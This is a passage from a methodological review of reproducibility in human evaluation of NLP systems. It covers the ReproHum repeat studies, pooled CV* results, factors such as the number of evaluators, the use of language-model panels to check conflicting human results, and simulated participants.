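Gu and colleagues compared their summariser, MemSum, with an older one, NeuSum. Both work by selecting sentences from an article. For each of 63 medical articles, evaluators saw the abstract beside a seven-sentence summary from each system and chose the better summary overall. The winner got rank 1 and the loser rank 2, so a lower average is better.

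Mille and Lorandi (2025), in *ReproHum #0729-04*, repeated this evaluation in Dublin with four computer science students, like the original evaluators. Junker (2025), in *ReproHum #0729-04*, used four students of computational linguistics and related fields in Bielefeld. Gu and colleagues had shared the form, but it could not save answers and lacked two features described in the paper. The Dublin team repaired it and restored one feature, a tool that highlighted similar sentences. Neither lab had the other, a button for skipping pairs that were too close to call, so their evaluators always had to choose.

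Belz and colleagues report that Dublin agreed with the original and Bielefeld did not:

| System | Original | Dublin | Bielefeld |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemSum | 1.38 | 1.27 | 1.49 |
| NeuSum | 1.57 | 1.33 | 1.46 |

However, the two labs calculated these averages differently. Junker averaged every evaluator's ranks. Mille and Lorandi first combined the four votes on each article and gave both systems rank 1 if the vote was tied, which happened for 25 of the 63 articles. Their figures imply that MemSum won 21 articles and NeuSum 17. When Mille and Lorandi averaged every rank, as Junker did, they got 1.47 for MemSum and 1.53 for NeuSum.

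It is unclear which calculation matches the original, because the original results file has only one judgment per article, although the paper mentions four evaluators. Mille and Lorandi took these to be combined votes, while Junker recorded each as one person's judgment. Junker's reading fits the published averages better. They imply 36 wins for MemSum, 24 for NeuSum and three ties, and the systems produced identical summaries for three articles. If four people had voted on each of the other 60, they would almost certainly have split evenly on a few, producing more ties.

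If Junker is right, the plain averages are the better comparison. Using them for Dublin would lower the mean CV* for the three runs from 33.89 to about 15.

The reversal also looks less serious when individual choices are counted. Evaluators preferred MemSum in 60% of the original judgments, about 53% of Dublin's and 48% of Bielefeld's. None of these differs significantly from an even split, as the original paper had already reported for its own result. Both labs reached much the same interpretation, that the two systems are very close in quality.

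Their evaluators' answers support this. Dublin's evaluators split evenly on 25 of 63 articles, and four people choosing at random would do so on about 24. Agreement was close to chance in Dublin (a Fleiss's kappa of 0.023) and only slightly better in Bielefeld (0.17). Junker found that for more than half of the articles, the two summaries shared at least five of their seven sentences. The evaluators also found the medical language difficult.

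### Comparing the explanations

Missing information is the most convincing explanation for the lower fluency scores. Two labs without the original instructions and training got similar results, and one evaluator is known to have applied a different idea of fluency. But the scores would be explained equally well if the two original evaluators were generous. The style transfer study differs because Prague knew about the practice session but could not hold it with crowdworkers. Better reporting would not have solved that problem, though a recording or a written list of the questions and answers might have helped.

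The factual error experiment had too few evaluators to show what went wrong. Its two evaluators came from the same faculty and may share habits that most readers do not. Ten evaluators from different backgrounds could have shown whether the flat result was peculiar to those two. More evaluators would be less useful for the summaries, where they would make the estimate of the preference more precise, but if the preference is close to 50%, different systems will keep coming first in repeats however many people take part.

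The fall of Paraphrase and the reversal between DExperts and DAPT on toxicity remain unexplained. In both cases the change was too large to dismiss as noise in the ratings, and the platform, the evaluators and the form all changed at once. The labs named plausible causes but did not test them. An analysis like Steen and Markert's of copied questions could be a first step, since theirs needed only the systems' outputs and no new evaluators.

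### What one repeat can establish

A single repeat can show that another lab can run the experiment and get a similar result, or that the published conclusion depends on something the paper did not specify. If the original evaluators find four times as many factual errors in DExperts' definitions as in the reranker's, and two other careful evaluators find slightly more in the reranker's, then not every pair of evaluators would conclude that DExperts makes more factual errors.

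It cannot show which pair was right. Agreement with the original is not proof either, because both runs could share a mistake, or the choices could be as easy as those between a copied question and a garbled one. When the true difference is small, the outcome of one repeat is close to random. ReproHum would have recorded a confirmed ranking if it had sent the summaries only to Dublin, and a failure if it had sent them only to Bielefeld.

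The second repeat planned for the style transfer study was still unfinished in July 2025, when Belz and colleagues published their overview. If its evaluators also put Paraphrase last, the Prague crowdworkers were probably not unusual, and researchers would next look at the missing practice session and the original ratings for an explanation. If they put it first, the Prague result most likely came from something particular to that repeat, such as how its six evaluators understood the question.

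## Patterns across the pooled reproductions

With only one or two repeats per study, labs could suggest why results differed but could not test their explanations. Pooling many reproductions might help, because a factor that matters should affect results across unrelated studies.

Belz and colleagues first pooled reproductions in 2023, using six from REPROLANG and the two ReproGen tasks. Five of the six compared several systems, and none of those five kept the original ranking on every quality criterion. Across the 17 results for individual criteria, CV* ranged from 6.11, for guessing which team's supporters a football report was written for, to 72.34, for saying how strongly one output was preferable to another.

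### The 26 results

Belz and colleagues' 2025 overview combines 26 results from the three ReproNLP editions, covering experiments from 18 papers. In the table, "runs" includes the original, "options" is the number of possible answers, and a range for the number of evaluators shows the sizes of the smallest and largest known groups.

| What evaluators judged | Method | Options | Evaluators | Runs | Mean CV* |
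|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness, cross-lingual summaries | Relative | 3 | 7 | 2 | 1.08 |
| Non-redundancy, dialogue summaries | Direct | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2.83 |
| Clarity, texts generated from data | Direct | 7 | 60 | 2 | 3.44 |
| Meaning kept, paraphrases (Hosking and Lapata) | Relative | 2 | 120 | 3 | 4.11 |
| Ease of understanding, medical texts | Relative | 4 | 40–98 | 2 | 5.95 |
| Meaning kept, paraphrases (Hosking and colleagues) | Relative | 2 | 180 | 3 | 6.15 |
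| Informativeness, dialogue summaries | Direct | 3 | 3 | 3 | 7.18 |
| Fluency, dialogue summaries | Direct | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9.89 |
| Social acceptability, statements about headlines | Direct | 2 | 42 | 2 | 10.46 |
| Supported facts, basketball reports | Count | 0–20 | 131–167 | 3 | 11.88 |
| Naturalness, synthetic speech | Relative | 3 | 34–157 | 3 | 14.55 |
| Plausibility, story after a simile | Labelling | 2 | 7–45 | 3 | 15.69 |
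| Plausibility, story after an idiom | Labelling | 2 | 4–35 | 3 | 18.35 |
| Conciseness, basketball reports | Relative | 2 | 206–262 | 3 | 20.48 |
| Coherence, basketball reports | Relative | 2 | 206–262 | 3 | 21.12 |
| Fluency, DExperts | Relative | 3 | 90–96 | 3 | 21.99 |
| Grammaticality, basketball reports | Relative | 2 | 206–262 | 3 | 22.36 |
| Readability, questions and answers | Direct | 5 | 5 | 2 | 25.85 |
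| Fluency, scientific definitions | Direct | 4 | 2 | 3 | 26.87 |
| Coverage, fact-checking explanations | Relative | 3 | 3 | 3 | 28.16 |
| Meaning kept, style transfer | Direct | 0–100 | 6 | 2 | 29.86 |
| Overall quality, MemSum | Relative | 2 | 4 | 3 | 33.89 |
| Informativeness, meeting summaries | Direct | 5 | 4 | 3 | 55.52 |
| Factual errors, scientific definitions | Direct | 2 | 2 | 2 | 58.71 |
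| Contradicted facts, basketball reports | Count | 0–20 | 131–167 | 3 | 84.78 |
| Redundancies, texts generated from data | Count | Open | 2 | 2 | 149.72 |

By the proposed bands, 8 results are good, 13 are medium and 5 are poor.

One of the medium results, the figure for synthetic speech, assumes that someone accidentally swapped the labels of two speech systems. Without that assumption, the mean CV* is 41.08 and the split becomes 8, 12 and 6. Belz and Thomson think a mix-up was likely because swapping the labels brings the repeats much closer to the original, but they do not know for certain which scores belong to which system. Because this correction was chosen for improving the match, it would make the result look better even if the original labels were right.

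The pool also leaves out some results. For the readability experiment, it includes only the repeat from Twente. Florescu and colleagues had repeated the same experiment a year earlier, outside the partner scheme, and Belz and Thomson give their mean CV* as 4.79. Using all three runs would lower the pooled figure from 25.85 to about 17. From the headlines study, the pool includes social acceptability but not overall quality, for which Belz reports a CV* of 44.83. It excludes the study of omissions and additions in translation because the two labs had corrected the faulty script differently.

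### The best result and the worst

The lowest CV* is for an experiment by Bai and colleagues on cross-lingual summarisation, in which the summary is in a different language from the source. Seven evaluators saw four summaries at a time, one of them a human reference, and picked the best and the worst. A system's score is the share of times it was picked as best minus the share of times it was picked as worst. The original scores were 0.26, 0.06, −0.13 and −0.18. A lab at Tianjin University repeated the experiment, also with seven evaluators, and got 0.25, 0.08, −0.13 and −0.19.

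That is a very close match, but the scoring helps keep CV* low. Best and worst choices cancel out across the systems, so the average score is always about zero, or 1 after shifting the scale to run from 0 to 2. All four systems scored fairly close to that average. If Tianjin had found the same four scores in reverse order, the mean CV* would have been only about 31, at the edge of the poor band.

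The highest CV* comes from an experiment by Kasner and Dušek, who counted redundancies in texts that six versions of their system had generated from data. Two evaluators at Technological University Dublin repeated the count:

| Version | Original | Repeat | CV* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full, 3 stages | 0 | 13 | 199.40 |
| Full, 2 stages | 1 | 11 | 166.17 |
| Full, 1 stage | 79 | 156 | 65.34 |
| Filtered, 3 stages | 0 | 9 | 199.40 |
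| Filtered, 2 stages | 0 | 10 | 199.40 |
| Filtered, 1 stage | 41 | 84 | 68.59 |

The highest possible CV* for two scores is 199.4, which occurs whenever exactly one score is zero. The CV* values for the three versions that originally had no redundancies would have been just as high if the Dublin evaluators had found only one redundancy in each.

The main finding was reproduced: the one-stage versions still had by far the most redundancies. Eleven of the 15 pairs kept their order. Three of the other four were tied at zero in the original but not in the new count, and the fourth differed by one redundancy in the original.

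Belz and colleagues point out that the two worst results both come from asking people to count things. One of these, on basketball reports, suggests that the size of the counts matters as much as the act of counting. The same evaluators read the same sentences and recorded on one form how many facts the data supported and how many it contradicted. CV* was 11.88 for supported facts and 84.78 for contradicted ones.

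Contradicted facts were rare in the original study, where systems averaged between 0.07 and 0.91 per sentence, compared with between 3.63 and 7.57 supported facts. The systems' averages changed by about 0.6 supported and 0.7 contradicted facts in one repeat, and by 0.7 and 1.2 in the other. Because CV* divides by the mean, similar changes can produce very different CV* values.

Contradicted facts had a far worse CV* than supported facts, but the repeats ranked the systems at least as consistently on them. Going by the published averages, the two repeats kept 9 and 8 of the 10 pairs of systems in the original order for contradicted facts, and 8 each for supported facts. Such counts are therefore an unreliable measure of how many errors a system makes, but they may still be useful for finding out which system makes more.

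### Number of evaluators

The number of evaluators is the factor with the most support. Of the 14 experiments in which every group of known size had at least seven evaluators, 13 have a CV* below 23, and the exception is the count of contradicted facts. Of the 11 experiments with six evaluators or fewer in every run, only three have a CV* below 25, and all three come from the same study of dialogue summaries. The median CV* is 13.2 for the experiments with larger groups and 28.2 for those with smaller ones.

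A cut-off of seven evaluators suits the data rather well, since it separates style transfer (six evaluators, 29.86) from Bai and colleagues (seven evaluators, 1.08). ReproHum originally planned to put the cut-off between five and six. With that division, the medians are 14.6 and 27.5, so the pattern does not depend on the choice of cut-off.

The link between more evaluators and better reproducibility is weaker in the older pool. Fourteen of the 17 results there involved at least seven evaluators in each run, and four of those 14 have a CV* above 30, including the worst. Still, there is independent reason to expect more evaluators to help, since differences in individual leniency and preference average out over more people.

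The pooled results no longer support a related claim by Belz and Thomson, who noticed in 2023 that results were better where the original and the repeats had the same number of evaluators. At the time, this rested on the dialogue summaries alone. The pool now contains many more experiments with matching numbers, including four of the five with poor results, and matching the number of evaluators does not enlarge a group that had only two to begin with.

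### Response options and task difficulty

Belz and colleagues also report that seven of the eight studies with a CV* under 11 offered evaluators three options or fewer, but their table has nine rows with a CV* under 11. The two exceptions are the clarity ratings on a seven-point scale and the ranking of four medical texts.

Seven of the nine experiments with the lowest results offered three options or fewer, but so did 17 of all 26 experiments. If the number of options made no difference, at least seven of the nine would still offer so few about 30% of the time. The medians favour short lists, at 15.7 compared with 26.9 for longer ones, but the experiments with longer lists include all three counting tasks. One of the worst results also came from a yes-or-no question about factual errors in definitions.

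Simpler tasks also seem to reproduce better, but this is harder to test because the pooled table doesn't record difficulty. A reader who already knows the results can easily find reasons why the tasks that reproduced poorly were hard. The overviews give plausible examples of hard tasks, such as checking scientific facts or judging whether a paragraph captures a meeting that fills several pages of transcript. But Bai and colleagues' evaluators had to compare four summaries with a source text, which sounds demanding, and their experiment has the best result of all. Belz and Thomson acknowledge an exception in the other direction, the fluency comparison for DExperts, which looked simple but reproduced less well than they expected.

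ReproHum rated the complexity of its first 20 candidate experiments before the repeats began, so the results of the repeats could not influence the ratings. To test the claim on the whole pool, people who had not seen the results would have to rate every experiment in the same way.

### Relative or direct judgment

Belz and colleagues suggest that relative judgment "seems to have the edge" over direct judgment, with an average CV* of 16.35 against 23.06. The averages are correct, but the medians from the same table reverse the order, at 20.5 for relative judgment and 18.2 for direct. The direct average is high because of two experiments, on meeting summaries and factual errors, and would be 14.55 without them.

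Part of the gap also comes from mixing experiments that had two runs with experiments that had three, although the overview warns that their CV* values are not directly comparable. Among experiments with three runs, the gap almost disappears, with averages of 19.2 and 20.5.

Basketball reports supply three of the 11 relative results, and dialogue summaries supply three of the 10 direct ones. When each paper's results are averaged so that it counts only once, the gap between the two kinds of judgment reappears, with a median CV* of 14.6 for relative judgments and 25.9 for direct ones. These medians come from only nine and seven papers, and by a rank test, a difference this large would arise by chance more than one time in four. In the older pool, the only relative judgment had the worst CV*, which points the other way.

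The biggest difficulty is that the relative experiments usually had more evaluators. Nine of the 11 had at least seven, compared with two of the 10 direct ones. Separating the two factors gives these medians:

| | Relative judgment | Direct judgment |
|---|---|---|
| At least 7 evaluators | 14.6 (9 results) | 7.0 (2 results) |
| 6 evaluators or fewer | 31.0 (2 results) | 26.4 (8 results) |

Direct judgment has the lower median in both rows. Two of the cells have only two results each, so this is not evidence that direct judgment is better, but it does mean that the apparent advantage of relative judgment could be due entirely to larger groups of evaluators. The same problem affects Belz and colleagues' comparison of three experiments on preserving meaning. The two with relative judgments did very well and the one with direct ratings did not, but the first two had at least 120 evaluators in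 each repeat and the third had six.

### Why the factors cannot be separated

Belz and colleagues also look at combinations of conditions. All seven experiments that used relative judgment, many evaluators, few options and a goodness criterion have a CV* under 22, the highest being 21.99. The grammaticality of basketball reports, at 22.36, meets the other three conditions but is excluded because grammaticality counts as correctness. Four conditions can be combined in many ways, so with 26 results, some combination is likely to have low CV* values by chance.

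The results in the 26 rows are also not fully independent. Eight of them come from the studies of basketball reports and dialogue summaries. For the basketball reports, grammaticality, coherence and conciseness have nearly the same CV*, mainly because the scores of one template-based system changed greatly on all three. Counting these as three separate successes or failures would overstate the evidence.

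Because all the experiments come from authors who still had their files, the pool may also give too favourable a picture of human evaluation in general. The selection could distort comparisons between factors too. For example, if researchers who ask two colleagues to rate some texts seldom keep records, the small studies in the pool would be unusually well organised.

Several patterns from earlier rounds no longer hold. The 2023 overview noted that reproducibility tended to be worse in the previous year's ReproGen studies when evaluators compared an output with the system's input. In the larger pool, the median CV* is 18.4 for experiments with this comparison and 20.5 for those in which evaluators judged the output alone. The three best-reproduced relative judgments of meaning or informativeness all required evaluators to compare the output with the input.

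ReproHum's balanced design was meant to settle such questions. In 2024, Belz and Thomson promised a more robust analysis once the second batch was complete. The team does not appear to have published it by December 2026, and the 2025 overview is still the latest pooled analysis. The three ReproNLP overviews include 34 repeats by partner labs, while the project had aimed for more than 50.

### When two labs repeat the same experiment

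The pool gives firmer evidence about how much results vary than about why. For seven experiments in the second batch, two labs finished a repeat, and the overviews compare each lab separately with the original:

| Experiment | CV*: first lab / second lab | Pairs in the original order: first lab / second lab |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases (Hosking and Lapata) | 4.81 / 5.05 | 6 of 6 / 6 of 6 |
| Paraphrases (Hosking and colleagues) | 3.37 / 6.62 | 6 of 6 / 6 of 6 |
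| Fluency, DExperts | 34.55 / 14.58 | 2 of 4 / 2 of 4 |
| Fluency, definitions | 20.50 / 40.62 | 3 of 3 / 3 of 3 |
| Coverage, fact-checking explanations | 18.49 / 32.56 | 3 of 3 / 1 of 3 |
| Overall quality, MemSum | 43.46 / 23.25 | 1 of 1 / 0 of 1 |
| Informativeness, meeting summaries | 52.07 / 70.53 | 12 of 21 / 18 of 21 |

In four of the seven, one lab's result would count as medium and the other's as poor. A lower CV* does not guarantee closer agreement with the original ranking either. For MemSum and the meeting summaries, the lab whose scores were further from the originals kept more pairs in their original order.

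In the evaluation of meeting summaries, the original evaluators gave the human-written summaries 4.70 out of 5. Evaluators at Charles University gave them 4.60 but scored the machine-written ones much lower than the original evaluators had, so the ranking mostly held. Evaluators at Bielefeld gave the human-written summaries only 2.40, a lower score than they gave two of the six systems.

In the fact-checking study, evaluators ranked three explanations of a verdict by how well they covered the important points. Loakman and Lin (2024) got the same order as the original study, but Gao, Ruan and Wan (2024) found that the explanation originally ranked first came last. Their evaluators agreed with each other slightly better than the original ones had, though agreement was low in both cases (0.20 compared with 0.12). The published scores are also in doubt, because both labs recalculated them from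 the original raw answers and neither got the published figures or matched the other.

In the second batch, 11 of the 22 repeats by partner labs kept every pair of systems in the original order. In the first batch, according to Belz and Thomson, no repeat did so on all its criteria. The difference does not mean that evaluations improved, because labs in the second batch repeated only one criterion each, which gave them fewer chances to fail. All 11 successes also compared four systems or fewer, and none of the five repeats with six or seven systems kept the full order.

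The largest reversal was in the first batch, in the evaluation of basketball reports. Evaluators in the original study and the first repeat ranked the template system last for grammaticality, coherence and conciseness, but those in the second repeat ranked it first on all three. On a scale from −100 to +100, its grammaticality score was −62 in the original, −23 in the first repeat and +17 in the second. Neither the second lab nor the organisers could explain the difference. The mean CV* for each criterion is still in the medium band because the other systems' scores changed much less.

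Eight of the 26 pooled results, including the best and the worst, are still based on a single repeat. Two labs repeating the same evaluation often got results in different bands, so a second repeat could easily change the band for several of these eight.

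## Language models as a check on conflicting human results

When two labs repeat an evaluation and get opposite results, their scores don't show which result is closer to the truth. In the study of basketball reports, only one of the two labs agreed with the original, but an original result can also be wrong. Repeating the evaluation with new people would help, but it costs money and the results may conflict again. In 2025, researchers at Dublin City University tried a cheaper option by giving the evaluators' task to language models.

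### Five evaluations with conflicting repeats

The idea came from an unexpected result in *Ask Me Like I'm Human* (Huidrom and Belz, 2025), which tested whether models could judge text from instructions written for people. On the basketball reports, the models agreed closely with one repeat of the human evaluation but not with the other.

In *Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations*, Huidrom and Belz (2025) tested whether this was a coincidence, using three studies whose two repeats had given conflicting results. They grouped eight open models, including versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen, into panels of three or four to match the number of human evaluators. They gave each model the human instructions as plain text, had it answer three times, and averaged its answers. The table shows how the panels' system scores correlated with those from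 each human run.

| Criterion | Systems | Panels | Original | Agreeing repeat | Conflicting repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, fact-checking explanations | 3 | 3 | 0.84 to 0.99 | 0.87 to 0.98 | −0.66 to 0.01 |
| Informativeness, meeting summaries | 7 | 9 | 0.89 to 0.97 | 0.94 to 0.98 | −0.15 to 0.06 |
| Coherence, basketball reports | 5 | 2 | 0.96 to 0.98 | 0.98 to 0.99 | −0.63 to −0.55 |
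| Conciseness, basketball reports | 5 | 2 | 0.98 to 0.99 | 0.90 to 0.94 | −0.62 to −0.48 |
| Grammaticality, basketball reports | 5 | 2 | 0.70 to 0.83 | 0.81 to 0.93 | 0.13 to 0.36 |

Every panel was closer to the original and one repeat than to the other repeat, though less clearly for grammaticality. Huidrom and Belz conclude that models can check human results when the human runs disagree strongly, several different models agree with each other, and those models clearly match one human run and not the other.

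For the meeting summaries, however, the correlations depend heavily on the human-written texts, which the original evaluators and all nine panels rated best. Without those texts, the panels' correlations with the original fall to between 0.21 and 0.57, while the two human runs that agreed still correlate at 0.88. The original evaluators ranked one system second among the six machine systems, but eight of the nine panels ranked it last. The panels' ratings are therefore good reason to doubt Bielefeld's low score for the human-written summaries, but weak evidence of which machine system was best.

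### The ReproNLP procedure

Belz and colleagues made the check part of ReproNLP in 2025 for experiments where at least one repeat disagreed with the original. The procedure goes as follows:

1. Use as many different models as there were human evaluators per item. If three people judged each summary, three models judge it.
2. Give the models the original instructions, removing only parts such as the consent form or a minimum working time.
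3. Describe the rating scale in words and specify an exact answer format, such as a letter between two tags, with nothing else.
4. Extract the answers automatically. If some don't fit the format, read a random 10% of each model's outputs and write new extraction rules based on them.
5. Assign random values to any answers that still can't be extracted.
6. Combine the answers in the same way as the original study did.

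Readers need to know how many random values there were, because such values make systems look more alike. The overview by Belz and colleagues does not give that number or name the models, so another lab could not repeat the checks exactly.

### The three checks of 2025

The overview applies the procedure to three experiments:

| Experiment | Models compared with | *r* | Pairs in the same order | Mean CV* |
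|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual errors, scientific definitions | Original | 0.98 | 3 of 3 | 24.42 |
| | Bucharest | −0.16 | 1 of 3 | 53.13 |
| Overall quality, MemSum | Original | 1 | 1 of 1 | 30.86 |
| | Dublin | 1 | 1 of 1 | 12.90 |
| | Bielefeld | −1 | 0 of 1 | 32.99 |
| Meaning kept, style transfer | Original | 0.70 | 10 of 15 | 34.17 |
| | Prague | 0.33 | 9 of 15 | 16.13 |

For the scientific definitions, the models agreed on errors in 25% of the reranker's definitions, 35% of GeDi's and 85% of DExperts'. The original study had ranked the three systems in the same order, while the Bucharest evaluators had found little difference between them. Belz and colleagues conclude that the original results are probably closer to the truth. That seems right for the ranking, since the gap between 25% and 85% is large.

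The result is less clear for the error rates themselves. If a definition counts as wrong when at least one judge objects, the reranker's error rate is 38% in the original, 78% in Bucharest and 68% for the models. By this measure, the models' scores are closer to Bucharest's (mean CV* of 13.41) than to the original's (35.18). The models' scores therefore support the claim that the reranker makes fewer errors than DExperts, but they don't support the impression that its errors are rare.

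The MemSum check is much weaker than its correlations of 1 and −1 suggest. The models gave MemSum an average rank of 1.33 and NeuSum 1.35. Combining the models' votes on each of the 63 articles, as the Dublin lab did with its evaluators' votes, gives 22 wins for MemSum, 21 for NeuSum and 20 ties. A different choice on one or two articles would have made the models agree with Bielefeld instead. This fits both labs' earlier conclusion that the two summarisers are about equally good.

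The language models did not resolve the conflict between the two human evaluations of style transfer. Their results were closer to the original evaluation by correlation but closer to the Prague one by CV*. They ranked the Paraphrase system second, while the original evaluators had ranked it first and the Prague evaluators last. Belz and colleagues suggested that perhaps neither human evaluation reflects the true picture, and planned to return to the question once the second repeat was complete.

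The overview also reports that adding the models "improved" CV* for most systems, but this is not evidence that the models were right, because CV* tends to fall when a third score joins two that are far apart. For example, scores of 45 and 55 have a CV* of 19.9. Adding a third score of 50 lowers it to 12.2, and adding 55 instead lowers it to 13.7, although the first two scores are still just as far apart.

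### When models match human judgments

*Ask Me Like I'm Human* gives the best case for using language models to check conflicting human results. It compared three models with the human scores from a 2020 competition in which 17 systems turned data into English text. The models' average scores correlated with the human averages at 0.93 to 0.97 on criteria about content, such as whether the text covered all the data. For fluency and text structure, the correlations were 0.78 and 0.76.

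Huidrom and Belz add that single human judges correlated with the human averages at only about 0.69, and infer that a model is a better choice than a few people. This comparison is probably unfair, because the models' figures match the published averages for whole systems, each based on 178 texts. The human figure looks like a correlation over individual texts, where one person's quirks don't average out.

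The models' correlation also depends on the range of system quality. Four of the 17 systems were much worse than the rest, and leaving them out lowers the correlation for correctness from 0.97 to about 0.59. Models can evidently tell a bad system from a good one, but two labs rarely disagree about that comparison.

Some errors depend on which systems the models judge. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model used as a judge overstates the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company or family, because it marks a wrong answer as right if it would have made the same mistake. This is a smaller problem for ReproHum, whose original studies date from 2022 or earlier, but it would matter more in disputes about newer systems.

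Other errors come from how the texts are presented. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested eight judges and found that more accurate ones were less affected by the order of two answers, but one of the stronger judges still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the answers were swapped. ReproNLP's procedure has no step for showing each pair in both orders. Adding one would be sensible when a single article can decide the outcome.

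### How much agreement between models proves

Huidrom and Belz treat agreement between panels as part of the evidence. But each of the nine panels that judged the meeting summaries used four of the same six models, so any two panels shared at least two models and were bound to give similar scores.

Different models also make some of the same mistakes. If the errors of *n* judges have an average correlation of ρ, the judges carry about as much information as

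*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured a ρ of 0.21 among ten models, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent judges. The errors of the most accurate models were even more strongly correlated, so better models would not remove the problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) puts the value of a nine-model panel at about two votes and finds that such panels barely beat their best member. Mixing model families does not make errors independent either, according to *When the Judge Changes*, if every model receives the same prompt. In ReproNLP's checks, every model does.

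The original studies may also have been in the models' training data. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024) warns that such leakage of test data can distort the results. The three studies that Huidrom and Belz used date from 2020 and 2021, before the models were released, and the original ratings of the fact-checking explanations are public. The example prompts label texts only by letter or number, so a model would have to recognise the texts and connect them with a published score. That seems unlikely, but nobody has ruled it out. Wherever the check gave a clear result on the ranking, it matched the original. This pattern would be expected if the data had leaked, but also if the original studies were mostly right.

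A more basic difficulty is that researchers trust model judges because their judgments agree with human ones, and here the human judgments are in dispute. Huidrom and Belz reply that the comparison includes a reliability check, since the models must closely match one of the human runs. But the same match is then used both to show that the models are reliable and to decide which human run to trust. If the models share a bias with one group of evaluators, such as a preference for long summaries, they will match that group for the wrong reason.

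Researchers could avoid this circularity by using texts with known faults. They could add false statements to some definitions, test whether the models and both groups of evaluators detect them, and give more weight to those that do. Hossain and colleagues similarly recommend measuring judges' accuracy and shared mistakes on a small set of trusted examples. This works for factual errors but is harder for fluency, where people may reasonably disagree.

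Without such a test, the models add modestly to what the human runs already show. In all five evaluations that Huidrom and Belz examined, the original agreed with one repeat, and two human runs against one is some evidence even without the models. The check adds most when an original has only one repeat and the two conflict, as with the scientific definitions.

Belz and colleagues think that if the models agree strongly with each other, with the original study and with one repeat, these results are more likely to be right than those of the repeat that disagrees. They stress that this does not mean the other lab did poor work, because its evaluators may have been an unusual sample.

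Huidrom and Belz suspect that a coding error separated the scores from the texts in the Bielefeld repeat, and that the second basketball lab's scores may have had their signs reversed. The published scores do not support a simple reversal. Flipping the signs would move the template system from first place to last, but it would also put the ED+CC system first on all three criteria, and no other human run or panel ranked it first on any of them. Finding out what happened would require checking the labs' files, and the models' disagreement is a good reason to do so.

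### Simulated participants

Other researchers use language models in place of the participants in whole experiments. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, November 2026) presents a tool that turns a published human study into a computer program. A language model reads the paper and its supplementary files, extracts the materials, procedure and analysis, and flags anything missing or contradictory. After a researcher corrects and approves the resulting description, the tool generates code that shows information to simulated participants, asks them questions and analyses their answers.

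The examples are classic experiments in psychology and economics. In one, participants choose a number from 0 to 100 in each round, and whoever comes closest to a set fraction of the group's average wins. The program has to collect the guesses, calculate the result and report it to everyone before the next round.

Twelve social scientists each tried the tool on a study they knew well, and all twelve got it to run. The tool flagged 98 points for them to resolve, between 4 and 15 per study. In one case, the scale described in the paper's methods section differed from the scale used in the experiment. Some flags arose because the tool had difficulty reading old scanned tables, not because the papers were at fault. Reviewing a study took about 20 minutes, whereas ReproHum spent months corresponding with authors, but the social scientists could fill gaps from memory.

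The November paper does not report how closely the simulated results matched the human ones, and it states that simulated runs cannot replace human evidence for claims about people. Some of the same researchers had measured the match in May. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) ran 12 well-known studies on ten models, with 6,588 simulated participants for each setup. Where people had shown an effect, half of the simulated results showed no effect or the opposite effect. Of the simulated effects in the right direction, 54% were less than half or more than twice the size of the human effect.

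In one of the 12 studies, participants choose between a certain outcome and a gamble. People tend to choose the certain outcome when the options are worded as gains and the gamble when they are worded as losses, but the models often chose the certain outcome in both cases. Giving the simulated participants an age, gender and occupation slightly improved the match with human results, and adding a life story made no difference on average.

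Memorisation does not seem to explain the results. Using an earlier version of the benchmark, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) found in *HumanStudy-Bench* that models usually recognised these famous studies but still failed to reproduce their results. The figures may not apply to NLP evaluations, because judging whether a sentence is fluent is a different task from reacting to a gamble as a person would. Most of the models were small or inexpensive, and stronger ones might do better.

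Simulated participants are already useful for testing whether a procedure can run. For example, they could have exposed the faulty script that kept only the last error in each sentence. If a simulated evaluator had marked four errors and the analysis had counted three, the researchers would have found the bug before paying anyone. This kind of test works even if the simulated answers don't resemble human ones.

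A simulated run of the style transfer study could confirm that every rewrite appears and every rating reaches the analysis, but it would not show whether people would respond in the same way. Researchers would still need ratings from crowdworkers to find out whether those who missed the practice session would mark down a faithful paraphrase for not being more positive.

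## Methods for making new studies repeatable, and their uptake

Researchers can use simulated evaluators to find faults in a script before paying real ones. Other methods have been proposed to prevent the errors and missing files that delayed ReproHum's partner labs. Some take very little time, but few authors seem to use them.

### Matching methods to failures

Thomson and colleagues ended their paper on common flaws with advice on avoiding them. The table pairs their main recommendations with failures that following them could have prevented.

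| Failure | Method |
|---|---|
| A script would have shown evaluators one system's texts twice, under two names | An automatic check that the systems' outputs differ |
| A script kept only the last error in each sentence | A second researcher who reads the code, or writes a separate version and compares the results |
| Evaluators typed two scores for a text with three sentences | A form with a menu for each sentence |
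| A lab overestimated how long a task would take and overpaid | A pilot with a few people |
| Researchers excluded people by a rule that nobody had recorded | A written rule, dated before the first rating |
| A system's score differed between a paper's text and its chart | A script that writes tables and charts directly from the data |
| Authors had lost the texts or the form | Public release of both with the paper |

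Checks on evaluation items should compare whole files, because two systems sometimes produce the same text, as MemSum and NeuSum did for three articles. Code review matters because software that hasn't been thoroughly tested typically has one or two defects per 100 lines, so a 300-line analysis script would contain three to six.

The main evidence for these methods is that each would have caught a known mistake. Thomson and colleagues do not compare error rates between studies that used the methods and studies that did not. Such a comparison is hardly necessary for menus and automatic checks, which make certain errors impossible or obvious. The value of reviews and pilots depends more on how carefully people carry them out. Using a pilot to choose the size of a study can also mislead a team, because three or four people give a very poor estimate of how much evaluators vary.

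Releasing the outputs and the form has the strongest support, because missing materials stopped more of ReproHum's planned repeats than anything else. Authors can release them on the day they publish, while they still have the files. A packaged copy of the software also helps, since the original may not run for other labs, as happened with the annotation tool the Prague lab tried to use.

### Preregistration

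Preregistration means recording a study's hypotheses, design and planned analysis before collecting the data. Van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer recommend it for NLP in *Preregistering NLP research* (2021). Researchers enter their plan on a website such as AsPredicted, which adds a time stamp. They state their main hypothesis, how they will measure the outcome, how many observations they will collect, which analyses they will run and which data they will exclude.

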